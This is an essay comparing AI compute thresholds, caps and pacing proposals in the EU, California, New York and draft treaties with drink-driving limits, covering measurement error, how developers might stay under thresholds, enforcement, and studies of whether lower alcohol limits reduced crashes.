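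Once a model counts as having systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are in addition to the documentation required from every developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide to which models are general-purpose.

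The thresholds in California and New York are fixed. A developer cannot contest them, and officials cannot extend the rules to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable it is. Both states put the heaviest duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
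| Can the company contest it? | Yes | No | No |
| Can officials add a model below it? | Yes | No | No |
| Testing | The law requires it | Under the company's own published safety plan | Under the company's own published safety plan |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Depends on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

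In California, a smaller developer above 10^26 operations must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. A developer above the revenue line must also publish a safety plan, follow it and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Professional drivers have a lower alcohol limit because they can do more harm, whereas the revenue test only identifies companies that can afford the extra work.

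Companies now keep separate systems for the law and for their own purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European act, says that it depends on legal compute thresholds and that the company's older Preparedness Framework does not.

The United States has no federal number in force. The 2023 executive order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but it did not forbid anything. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI after training, covers both this order and the European presumption, which is in force. Neither sets any duty based on the computation a model uses when it answers.

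Federal officials returned to the subject in 2026, mostly through agreements. In May the Commerce Department's AI testing centre announced that it would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had renegotiated its earlier deals with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The June executive order then called for a classified test to define a "covered frontier model". By August smaller developers were unhappy that the government was keeping its rulebook private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). In Kaplow's terms, a secret threshold serves companies that don't know it poorly, because they still have to guess even though officials have done the work of writing a rule.

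On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which "super intelligence" means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

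### Proposals for caps

All of these measures let a company build a larger model if it does the required work, but several draft treaties would forbid it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical caps. One draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. These caps differ by a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of four among the alcohol limits in force.

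Three of the four drafts also include a lower threshold, set at a hundredth of the cap, above which developers would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. Two drafts also limit hardware speed, one to 10^19 operations per second and the other to 10^20. At 10^20, a developer would need about 116 days to reach a total of 10^27 operations. At 10^19, it would need more than three years, so the speed limit would delay large models long before they reached the cap.

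The leading companies have proposed caps that would rise over time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman said the limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*), and that they could also rise as people's own abilities grew.

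OpenAI has suggested pretraining loss as the measure, though Kaplan, at Anthropic, has described drawbacks of basing a limit on it. According to thezvi, Altman has linked the idea to the White House accord because its signatories agreed to develop common standards, and he thinks loss could help with that. The accord does not commit anyone to a limit, so Altman is expressing a hope about what the companies may agree on next.

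Germany similarly starts new drivers at a limit of zero and moves them to the ordinary limit with age and experience. The German limit rises on a fixed schedule, while OpenAI's would rise when somebody judged the safeguards good enough. That person would also have to decide which people and which tasks to compare the model with.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to limit the speed of AI improvement instead of its level. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Three of them, covering risk assessment, testing and embedded outside evaluators, are the kind of duties a trigger brings. The other two would set speed limits on AI that improves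 AI and pace the most advanced models. He rejected a full halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. A pacing law is therefore a series of caps with dates and, like a fixed cap, it needs a measure of capability.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each generation and cannot start the next one until the wait is over. A 14-day wait cuts its output from about four generations a year to three and a half, and a 90-day wait cuts it to two. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. A wait also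 avoids the hardest part of setting a cap, since nobody has to say which capability level is too dangerous.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A limit that stops every company at the same level may help the one that reaches it first, because that company can keep selling its model while competitors catch up. This objection is a reason for a legislature to choose the limits, but it does not show that limits are wrong.

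Legislators have also tried to limit risk without setting a number. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the amended act omits it. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model if it finds a serious risk. That decision depends on evidence about the model, and the model's compute only determines whether the heavier duties apply.

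### Why a rough number may be good enough for a trigger

In England, police first breath-test drivers at the roadside with a quick handheld device. If the result is positive, they can arrest the driver and take a more accurate reading, usually at the station. Suppose they stop 1,000 drivers, 20 of whom are over the limit, and the device flags 19 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980 (5%). Most of the 68 flagged drivers are under the limit. That is tolerable if they only have to take a second test, but not if the roadside result is enough to convict them.

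Training compute is a much worse measure of a model's abilities than a handheld breath tester is of a driver's blood alcohol. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends it as a "filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" rather than as an end in itself. One reason, from Ansari, is that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design may take only 10^24 in another that does more computation when answering. A cap at 10^25 would stop the first model and allow the second, even though both have the same ability.

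Invented figures can illustrate the cost of this roughness. Suppose 40 models exceed a threshold, four of them are dangerous, and each harmless model is worth $1 billion a year. The duties under a trigger cost $10 million per model and lead developers to stop or fix two of the dangerous models. A one-year cap stops all four, along with the 36 harmless models. The right-hand column shows the results with a better measure, which catches the same four dangerous models but only four harmless ones.

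| | Rough measure | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Models over the threshold | 40 | 8 |
| Dangerous models among them | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of duties under a trigger | $0.4 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Benefits lost under a one-year cap | $36 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected harm per dangerous model above which the cap is better | $17.8 billion | $1.96 billion |

The last row comes from the two dangerous models that the trigger misses. With the rough measure, the cap costs $35.6 billion more than the trigger, so it is justified only if each missed model would do at least $17.8 billion in expected harm. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, that means each dangerous model must have at least a 1.8% chance of causing it. With the better measure, the chance needed is about 0.2%. For a $1 billion disaster, the minimum in New York's definition, the cap isn't worthwhile with either measure, even if each dangerous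 model is certain to cause one.

The same arithmetic is the best argument for a cap. Anyone who thinks a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe should accept even the rough cap, since the expected harm of $50 billion is well above $17.8 billion. To answer this argument, a critic has to dispute the size of the risk, because showing that compute is a poor measure is not enough.

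Supporters of caps can also cite the history of drink-driving law. Norway enforced its 0.05 limit with prison long before anyone had a risk curve, and many countries later settled on the same figure. American states began with a presumption that drivers over the limit were impaired, which drivers contested case by case. AI companies have far more experts and lawyers than any driver, so a European presumption that companies can contest may prove harder to enforce than a plain ban. California's act gives no official the power to stop a developer from releasing a model after reporting an alarming test result.

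The Norwegian example is weaker than it looks, because a driver could comply by drinking less or taking a taxi. A 0.05 limit that was too strict would have caused some inconvenience. A compute cap that is too strict may deprive people of medicines and other products that nobody can yet identify, and one that is too loose will not prevent the catastrophe it was meant to stop.

A licence is a compromise between a trigger and a cap. A company whose model exceeds the number has to stop and present evidence, and may continue only if the evidence is good enough. A rough number does less harm than it would as a cap, because a harmless model that exceeds it is delayed rather than banned. This is true only if tests can show that a safe model is safe. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous ability in Claude Opus 4, and released it with stronger safeguards. A licence that required the company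 to rule out the ability would have kept the model off the market. As models become too capable for the available tests to prove them safe, regulators would refuse more of them for lack of evidence, and the licensing threshold would in practice become a cap.

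## Testing compliance and preventing avoidance

Driving bans and AI licences both depend on determining whether a driver or a model is over the limit. Every measurement has some error, and drivers and companies have reasons to want a low reading.

### The error in a breath or blood test

The handheld device that British police use at the roadside contains a fuel cell, in which alcohol from the breath reacts at an electrode and produces a small electric current. The larger machine at the police station, which usually supplies the evidence for court, passes infrared light through the breath and measures how much the alcohol absorbs. This machine checks itself against a gas with a known alcohol content. The driver gives two samples, and only the lower reading counts in law.

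Several things can still make a reading wrong. Alcohol left in the mouth by a recent drink raises it, so officers may have to wait before testing. Warm breath carries more alcohol, and a long breath reads higher than a short one because it brings up air from deeper in the lungs. People also differ in how much alcohol passes from their blood into their breath. The British limits assume a blood-to-breath ratio of 2,300 to 1, but the true ratio runs from roughly 1,900 to 2,900. Drivers with a BAC of exactly 0.08 could therefore show between 28 and 42 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, compared with a limit of 35. Parliament avoided this problem by making it an offence in its own right to exceed the breath limit.

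Blood tests are more precise. A laboratory turns the alcohol in the sample into vapour and separates it from other substances before measuring it. British laboratories then subtract 6 milligrams from the result, or 6% if it is above 100 milligrams, so the measured level must be about 87 milligrams for the reported figure to exceed the limit of 80.

Police make a larger allowance for breath. In England and Wales they normally charge drivers only at 40 micrograms or more, although the limit is 35. At the blood-to-breath ratio used for the British limits, 40 micrograms corresponds to a BAC of 0.092.

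An invented example shows what the allowance does. Suppose there are 100 drivers at each true level of 30, 32, 34, 36, 38, 40 and 42 micrograms. The limit is 35, so 300 drivers are under it and 400 are over it. Readings scatter around the true level in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 micrograms. A driver at 34 gets a reading over 35 if the error is more than 1 microgram upwards, which happens 31% of the time. The table also covers a faulty machine that always reads 3 micrograms too high.

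| Police charge when | Good machine: wrongly charged | Good machine: wrongly released | Faulty machine: wrongly charged | Faulty machine: wrongly released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading is over 35 | 38 | 38 | 150 | 2 |
| The lower of two is over 35 | 10 | 66 | 98 | 5 |
| The lower of two is 40 or more | 0 | 302 | 0 | 157 |

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. With a good machine, raising the threshold from 35 to 40 releases about 24 more guilty drivers for each innocent one it protects, too many by Blackstone's standard. With the faulty machine, it releases fewer than two. A second reading removes much of the random error but does little about a fault that affects both readings, so such faults are the main justification for the allowance.

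The driver should get the benefit of the doubt here, because a conviction brings a criminal record and a ban of at least a year. The extra crash risk is modest. Going by the Virginia Beach results, a driver at 0.092 is about a fifth more likely to crash than one at 0.08.

### Measuring a training run

For AI, developers measure their own training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) let them calculate the total from either the hardware or the model's size.

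The weakest input to the hardware calculation is utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. In one example, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and estimates that a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. But Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%, which would put the same run between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23. Chips also perform about twice as many operations a second when they use numbers with half as many digits. The Commission counts every operation equally, so an inspector who assumes the wrong number format can get a total that is wrong by a factor of two.

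The calculation from model size gives too high a figure for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, unless the developer counts just the active ones. It also misses the extra operations needed for very long training texts. About 5% of the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used such texts. For that model, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

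Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 estimates. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates were 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. The Commission asks for only one method, so a company in this example could report only the lower figure.

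The Commission accepts any method that the company believes to be accurate within 30% of the figure it reports. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, even an honest report leaves it unclear whether the model is above the 10^25 threshold. This margin is about twice the British breath allowance, which is 14% of the limit. It matters less than it seems, because if better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, they make up for a 30% difference in compute in about three and a half months.

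A company close to the threshold does not deserve the same benefit of the doubt as a driver, because notifying the Commission is not a punishment. The Commission currently uses 10^25 both to require notification and to fine companies that fail to notify. It could instead require notification from an estimate of 7.7 × 10^24, the lowest at which the true total might exceed 10^25, and fine a company for failing to notify only when an audit found more than 1.3 × 10^25, so that no company was fined for an honest error.

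### What "cumulative" covers

The AI Act sets its threshold on "cumulative" compute, and the Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including their own fine-tuning, even after release. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule that would count an operation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on that model's current state.

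| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and the developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
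| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations for training and 4 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The company is over the threshold by the Commission's count but not by the researchers'. The Commission's approach follows the Act more closely, because the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The researchers' approach is easier to apply, because developers often buy data or take it from models whose owners publish no compute figures.

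The researchers tested their rule on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Producing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, 540 times as many as the roughly 10^11 needed to train on it. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the operations. The researchers include self-play in the count because the moves it produced were useful mainly to that program at that stage of its learning.

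Their other case is Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers improved it by collecting pairs of better and worse answers, many of them from other companies' models, and training it to prefer the better ones. Under the researchers' rule, this stage used about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training. It raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A stage that small would not register under any plausible compute threshold. The researchers would let developers skip detailed tracking of compute that adds up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about it because of a particular risk.

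### When a company must notify

Police can test a driver only once the driver is on the road, but a company plans a large training run months ahead. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate their total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is under, they have to keep tracking their compute, because later training may take the model over the threshold. A notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

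Erben and colleagues looked at when a company can reasonably be said to know the total compute it will use to train a model. Three to twelve months before training, it has only rough designs. Once it commits its chips, between a few days and two weeks before training starts, its estimate is reliable and it has not yet spent most of the money. The figure would be exact after training, but that would be two to six months too late to prepare for the model. The researchers suggest an early notice, followed by fuller reports after training and again when the model is final. Continuous training, in which a company keeps updating one model, would make all of these dates less clear.

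### Ways to stay under a compute number

Staying under a compute threshold generally takes more work than making a pretraining loss look worse. But most of the ways to stay under it also save money, and developers already use them for that reason, so a regulator will find it hard to prove that a company used one to avoid the rules.

- **Fine-tuning a smaller model.** Well-chosen extra training can add a lot of ability cheaply. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, a small model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% for about 2% more compute. Small models still lack the broad reasoning of large ones. If a different company does the fine-tuning, the Commission normally treats it as responsible for a new model only when it uses more than a third of the original model's compute.
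- **Reusing parts of existing models.** Developers can merge trained models or build a larger one from them. If they combined ten unrelated models of 10^25 each, the Commission's approach would give a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest of the ten when developers assemble models this way, and admit that companies could use this to hide compute.
- **Distillation.** A large model teaches a smaller one, which learns much of what the large one can do. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, pointed out that a company could keep the large model off the European market and sell only the small one.
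- **Spending more compute at the time of use.** A model can reason for longer, or try many answers and choose the best, without any additional training.

Harned also described researchers who linked six openly available models and beat GPT-4o on an automated test of answer quality. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of linked models, because they doubt that linked models have abilities that the individual models lack. The result is only weak evidence against their view, because the test measured which answers people would prefer, not whether the linked models could do anything dangerous.

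No regime now in force imposes duties based on the compute a model uses when it answers. Ansari found that neither the British code of practice nor the European rules cover it, and the Californian and New York totals count only training and later modification. Erben and colleagues defend this for thresholds aimed at developers, because customers often decide how much compute to spend on an answer. Enforcing a rule on use would also mean tracking a huge number of small requests, which raises privacy problems that tracking a few long training runs does not. Technology is less of an obstacle. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI use and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen, though none would be adequate against a state that wanted to evade it.

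The European Commission can partly counter all four methods by designating a capable model that is below the threshold, but it has to learn about the model first.

### What drivers do, and what the law does about it

| What drivers do | The legal answer | The closest answer for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the test | Refusal is itself an offence | The Commission can classify the model without the company's notice, and fine the company |
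| Contest the device | Calibration records and a second sample | The company must disprove the presumption, and its duties continue while it tries |
| Delay until the alcohol level falls | Calculation back to the time of driving | Written records of how the company estimated its compute |
| Hope that nobody stops them | Random breath tests | Checks on cloud customers and large data centres, mostly still proposals |

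In England, a driver who refuses to give a sample at the police station faces at least a year's ban, as a drunk driver does. Without that rule, the drunkest drivers would gain most by refusing. American states punish refusal too, but in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016) the Supreme Court ruled that they may make it a crime to refuse a breath test but not a warrantless blood test, because taking blood is more intrusive. AI inspections could also distinguish between tests by how intrusive they are. A regulator can more easily justify demanding records of chip use than model designs or training data, because the records reveal less about a company's methods.

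British drivers whose breath test showed 50 micrograms of alcohol or less per 100 ml of breath could once insist on a blood or urine test instead. Parliament abolished that right in 2015, partly because drivers' alcohol levels fell while they waited for the second test. The total computation used in a training run cannot fall with time, but a company can lose or delete the records of it.

Audits are the nearest equivalent to a second sample in drink-driving cases. A tenfold gap between the compute calculated from hardware and the compute calculated from model size would be evidence of a false report, but a dishonest company could adjust both figures to match. Records from a cloud provider would be harder to fake, though some developers own their data centres and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European,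 American and British approaches all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical check.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Evaluations can also expose doubtful compute figures. If a model performs far better than its reported compute would predict, the Commission has reason to question the figure, but the result alone doesn't justify a fine because better data or methods could explain it equally well. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

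Finding undeclared training runs is harder. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy. Suppose it checked 10,000 computing jobs, of which 100 were large training runs, and was 95% accurate on both kinds of job. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. That is accurate enough for deciding whom to question, just as a roadside breath test is accurate enough for deciding whom to test further. Nobody has systematically tested such software against companies that disguise their work.

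Whistleblower protection suits AI better than driving because a large training run takes months and many employees know its size, whereas a driver can drink alone. European law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Their reports would help most against false figures and hidden training runs, and less against a company that stays below the limit by a lawful method, because its employees would have no breach to report.

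Embedded evaluators could see that kind of avoidance because they watch how a company builds and runs its models rather than relying on one reported total. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so evaluators could be placed in each of them, whereas police could not put an officer in every car. But the evaluators work there by agreement, and the company can redact their findings, as Anthropic did with METR's. English law does not let a driver choose which part of a breath test the court may see, and evaluators would need a similar legal right of access before a regulator could treat their findings as independent.

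## Checking whether a limit reduced harm

Tests show how many drivers obey a limit, and crash studies establish that a driver at 0.08 is more dangerous than a sober one, but neither shows whether the limit prevents crashes. Even if the risk curve is accurate, a lower limit saves lives only if drivers respond to it. They have to hear about the new limit, expect the police to enforce it, and then drink less or leave the car at home.

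The effect could also be larger than the curve suggests, because a lower limit might persuade people who would have driven at 0.15 to take a taxi.

### Ways to look for an effect

Suppose a state lowers its limit and counts its road deaths in the year before and the year after. The figures are invented.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the new limit | 200 | 170 | −15% |
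| Neighbour with the old limit | 300 | 270 | −10% |

The 15% fall is a poor estimate of the law's effect, because deaths also fell by 10% in the neighbouring state, perhaps thanks to safer cars. Relative to the neighbour, deaths fell by 5.6% (0.85 divided by 0.90 is 0.944). This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that deaths in both states would have changed at the same rate without the law. A researcher who picked a neighbour where deaths fell by 15% would therefore find no effect. The death counts are also small, so the 95% interval runs from a 27% fall to a 23% rise.

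A time-series study uses many months of data from before the law to project what would have happened without it. Researchers then check whether the actual figures depart from the projection when the law starts. This accounts for an existing trend, but it doesn't separate the law's effect from that of another law that starts in the same year.

A regression-discontinuity study compares people just above a numerical line with people just below it. The two groups are nearly alike apart from the punishment, so the punishment probably caused any sudden difference in their later behaviour. The design fails if people can choose which side of the line they fall on.

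### The American move to 0.08

By 1999, seven studies had examined American states that had cut their limits to 0.08. Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to review the studies. The table summarises the results in GAO's *Highway Safety* (1999).

| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| California, 1991 | 12% fewer alcohol-related deaths |
| Five states, NHTSA staff, 1994 | 9 of 30 measures fell significantly |
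| California, 1995 | No significant fall in serious crashes with reported drinking |
| Five states, Boston University, 1996 | 16% greater fall than in comparison states |
| Eleven states, 1999 | 9 of 33 measures fell significantly |
| North Carolina, 1999 | No clear effect |
| All states, 1999 | 8% fall in drinking drivers relative to sober ones |

Six months after California's 0.08 limit took effect, the state also began taking licences away from drivers it judged to be drunk. The 1991 study had only one year of later data and could not separate the effects of the two laws. The 1995 study, which had four years of later data, linked the licence law to a fall of 9% to 13% in serious crashes with reported drinking, and concluded that the two laws had most likely worked together.

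The Boston University team, led by Ralph Hingson, paired each of the first five states to adopt a 0.08 limit with a nearby state that had kept 0.10. It estimated that a national limit of 0.08 would prevent 500 to 600 fatal crashes a year, and President Clinton quoted the higher figure. GAO objected that the team had not explained how it chose the comparison states. One of the 0.08 states used random roadside checkpoints, while its partner prohibited them. Two of the five did no better than their partners. The *DUI/DWI Fact Sheet* from the National Motorists Association, a drivers' lobby group, describes a re-analysis that failed to reproduce the result.

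*The Effects of 0.08 BAC Laws* (Apsler, Char and colleagues, 1999) tested three measures in each of 11 states after allowing for existing trends. GAO stressed that only 9 of the 33 results were statistically significant falls. But if the laws had had no effect, chance would have produced about one, so nine is hard to attribute to chance, even though the measures within a state overlap.

North Carolina was one of the states where the 11-state study found a fall, but a University of North Carolina team found no clear effect of the same law. The 11-state study relied on the ratio of deaths involving drivers at 0.10 or above to deaths involving sober drivers. After the law, deaths involving sober drivers rose markedly while deaths involving drinkers continued an earlier decline, so the ratio fell. One of the study's researchers argued that deaths involving drinkers would also have risen without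 the law. The university team looked for an abrupt change in the decline and found none that it could attribute to the law. NHTSA's summary, *Recent Studies of the Effects of .08 BAC Legislation*, attributed some of the disagreement to the different periods the two teams compared. The university team's reading is safer, because the data cannot show that whatever raised deaths involving sober drivers would have raised deaths involving drinkers equally.

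The study of all 50 states also used a ratio of drinking to sober drivers in fatal crashes, and ratios can make an effect look bigger. Between 1995 and 1997, the number of drinking drivers in these crashes fell by 6% and the number of sober ones rose by 3%, so the ratio fell by 9%. The researchers estimated that 0.08 laws had saved 274 lives, with a range from 88 to 472. They found a fall of about 8% both for drivers under 0.10 and for drivers above it. This could mean that a lower limit deters heavy drinkers too, or that the states that adopted 0.08 were getting tougher on drink-driving in other ways.

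GAO found strong indications that 0.08 laws saved lives when combined with licence revocation, publicity and enforcement, but the evidence did not conclusively show that the laws reduced crashes by themselves.

Later studies used data on many states over many years. Dee (2001), in *Does setting limits save lives?*, found that 0.08 laws had reduced traffic deaths, usually quoted as a fall of about 7%, with a particular effect among younger adults. Freeman (2005), in *Drunk Driving Legislation and Traffic Fatalities*, found no evidence of a reduction after correcting for the tendency of states with few deaths one year to have few the next. Ignoring this tendency makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Scherer and Fell (2019) covered all 50 states and estimated a fall of about 10% in drinking drivers' fatal crash rates. Most of the estimates point to a modest benefit, but it is hard to separate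 from the effects of everything else the states were doing.

### Utah's limit of 0.05

Utah's governor signed a 0.05 blood alcohol limit into law in March 2017, and it took effect on 30 December 2018. Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues (2022) assessed it for NHTSA in *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law*. Fatal crashes fell from 259 in 2016 to 225 in 2019, although people drove more. The fatal crash rate per mile driven fell by 19.8%, compared with 5.6% in the rest of the country. Drink- and drug-driving arrests did not surge, and alcohol sales kept growing.

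Utah has few fatal crashes, so chance could explain much of this. Its rate fell by about 15% relative to the rest of the country, with a 95% interval from a 29% fall to a 2% rise. The evaluators therefore also ran time-series models on crashes of every severity.

| Change from the projected level | After the law passed (21 months) | After it took effect (12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes per mile | −11.5% | −9.6% |
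| Single-vehicle night crashes per mile | −12.3% | −7.8% (not significant) |
| Crashes per mile with a driver at 0.05 or more | −24.0% | −14.7% (not significant) |
| Share of crash drivers at 0.05 or more | −22.7% | −22.5% |

Crashes of all kinds fell by about 10%. Alcohol plays a part in too few crashes for a lower limit to have caused a drop that large, so something else must have been making Utah's roads safer or changing its records. The last row is better evidence, because anything that affects all drivers equally cancels out. But the police recorded no BAC for 97% of the drivers, and a small change in whom they tested could have changed the figure.

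The falls also began 21 months before the new limit took effect. Thomas and colleagues pointed to the publicity when the law passed, and to a 2018 survey in which 27% of drinkers thought the limit was already 0.05. That explanation is plausible, but an unrelated cause that began in 2017 would produce the same pattern. The evaluators acknowledged that they could not control for many other influences, such as new driver-assistance technology, and that Utah, with its strict alcohol laws, may not be typical.

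One year was also a short test. *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) gives 27 alcohol-related deaths for 2019 and 48, 61, 67 and 47 for the next four years. These figures do not show that the law failed, because the pandemic changed how people drove from 2020 and road deaths of all kinds rose. But alcohol-related deaths made up 11% of Utah's road deaths in 2019 and 17% to 21% in each of the later years, so 2019 was an unusually favourable year by which to judge the law.

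### Scotland's cut from 0.08 to 0.05

Scotland lowered its limit in December 2014, weeks after the bill reached its parliament, while England and Wales kept theirs. Haghpanahan and colleagues compared weekly accident rates in Scotland with those in England and Wales from 2013 to 2016. The Scottish rate after the change was 1.01 times the expected rate (95% interval 0.94 to 1.08). Relative to England and Wales, it was 7% higher.

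A lower limit is unlikely to have caused the 7% rise in accidents, so the two sides of the border were probably diverging for other reasons. The comparison can therefore be wrong by about as much as the benefits claimed in other studies.

Cooper, Gehrsitz and McIntyre (2018), in *Drink, Death and Driving*, used monthly figures for Scotland and ten regions of England and Wales from 2009 to 2016. They also found no effect on accidents or deaths, and described the results as reasonably precise zeros. They could rule out a fall in accidents of more than about 5.5%, and contrasted this with a 16.5% fall in deaths, a figure they attributed to Dee. The contrast is much weaker with the 7% usually quoted from Dee. They estimated that deaths fell by about 3%, with a margin of error that allows for a fall of about 6%.

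Counting all accidents is also an insensitive way to detect a change in drink-driving. In Britain, drink-drive collisions account for about 5% of road casualties. If a lower limit prevented a fifth of those casualties, the total would fall by only 1%, which is too little for either study to have detected.

Francesconi and James (2021), in *None for the Road?*, looked specifically at drink-drive accidents. They compared Scottish local authorities with all those in England and Wales, then with those near the border, and finally with a group selected statistically to match Scotland's earlier trend. None of the comparisons showed a fall. Their later summary, *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders*, offered three explanations: taxis and buses had become no cheaper or more frequent, the police had not stepped up enforcement, and many drink-drive collisions involve drivers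 far above either limit. The University of Bath reported that officers carried out no more breath tests after the change than before. Police Scotland called the findings of Haghpanahan's team "premature", according to the Evening Times, but the later work reached the same result.

Results from other countries fit the explanation about enforcement, though not perfectly. AAAM, which supports a limit of 0.05, cites an 18% fall in fatal collisions in Queensland, Australia, and a 9.4% fall in alcohol-related crashes as a share of all crashes in Austria. Austria ran intense police and media campaigns at the same time, and another researcher attributed part of Queensland's later improvement to increased enforcement. AAAM argues that any extra policing prompted by a lower limit counts as a benefit of the law. That is reasonable, but Scotland shows that a legislature cannot rely on a lower limit to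 prompt more policing. In a comparison of 15 European countries, limits of 0.05 or lower were associated with 7.4% fewer deaths per distance driven. After adjustment for random breath testing, the difference was 4.3% and no longer statistically significant.

Early results can also mislead. In the Netherlands, the share of drivers over 0.05 fell from more than 15% to 2% in the first year of a 0.05 limit, then rose to 12% and stayed there for a decade. In Denmark, more drivers said they would have at most one drink before driving, but alcohol-related crashes did not fall in the first year. Lowering the limit below 0.05 may not help. *Not a Sip* (Ramasco, 2025) found no sizeable fall in deaths from laws that allow drivers no alcohol.

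### Drivers just above and just below the line

The economist Benjamin Hansen studied records of more than 500,000 breath tests from Washington State, where drivers at 0.08 face a conviction and those at 0.15 face heavier penalties. In a 2015 paper, he used a regression-discontinuity design to compare how often drivers on either side of each threshold were caught drink-driving again within four years. Drivers just over 0.08 were up to 2 percentage points less likely to reoffend than those just under it, a fall of 17%. Crossing the 0.15 threshold cut reoffending by another percentage point, or 9%.

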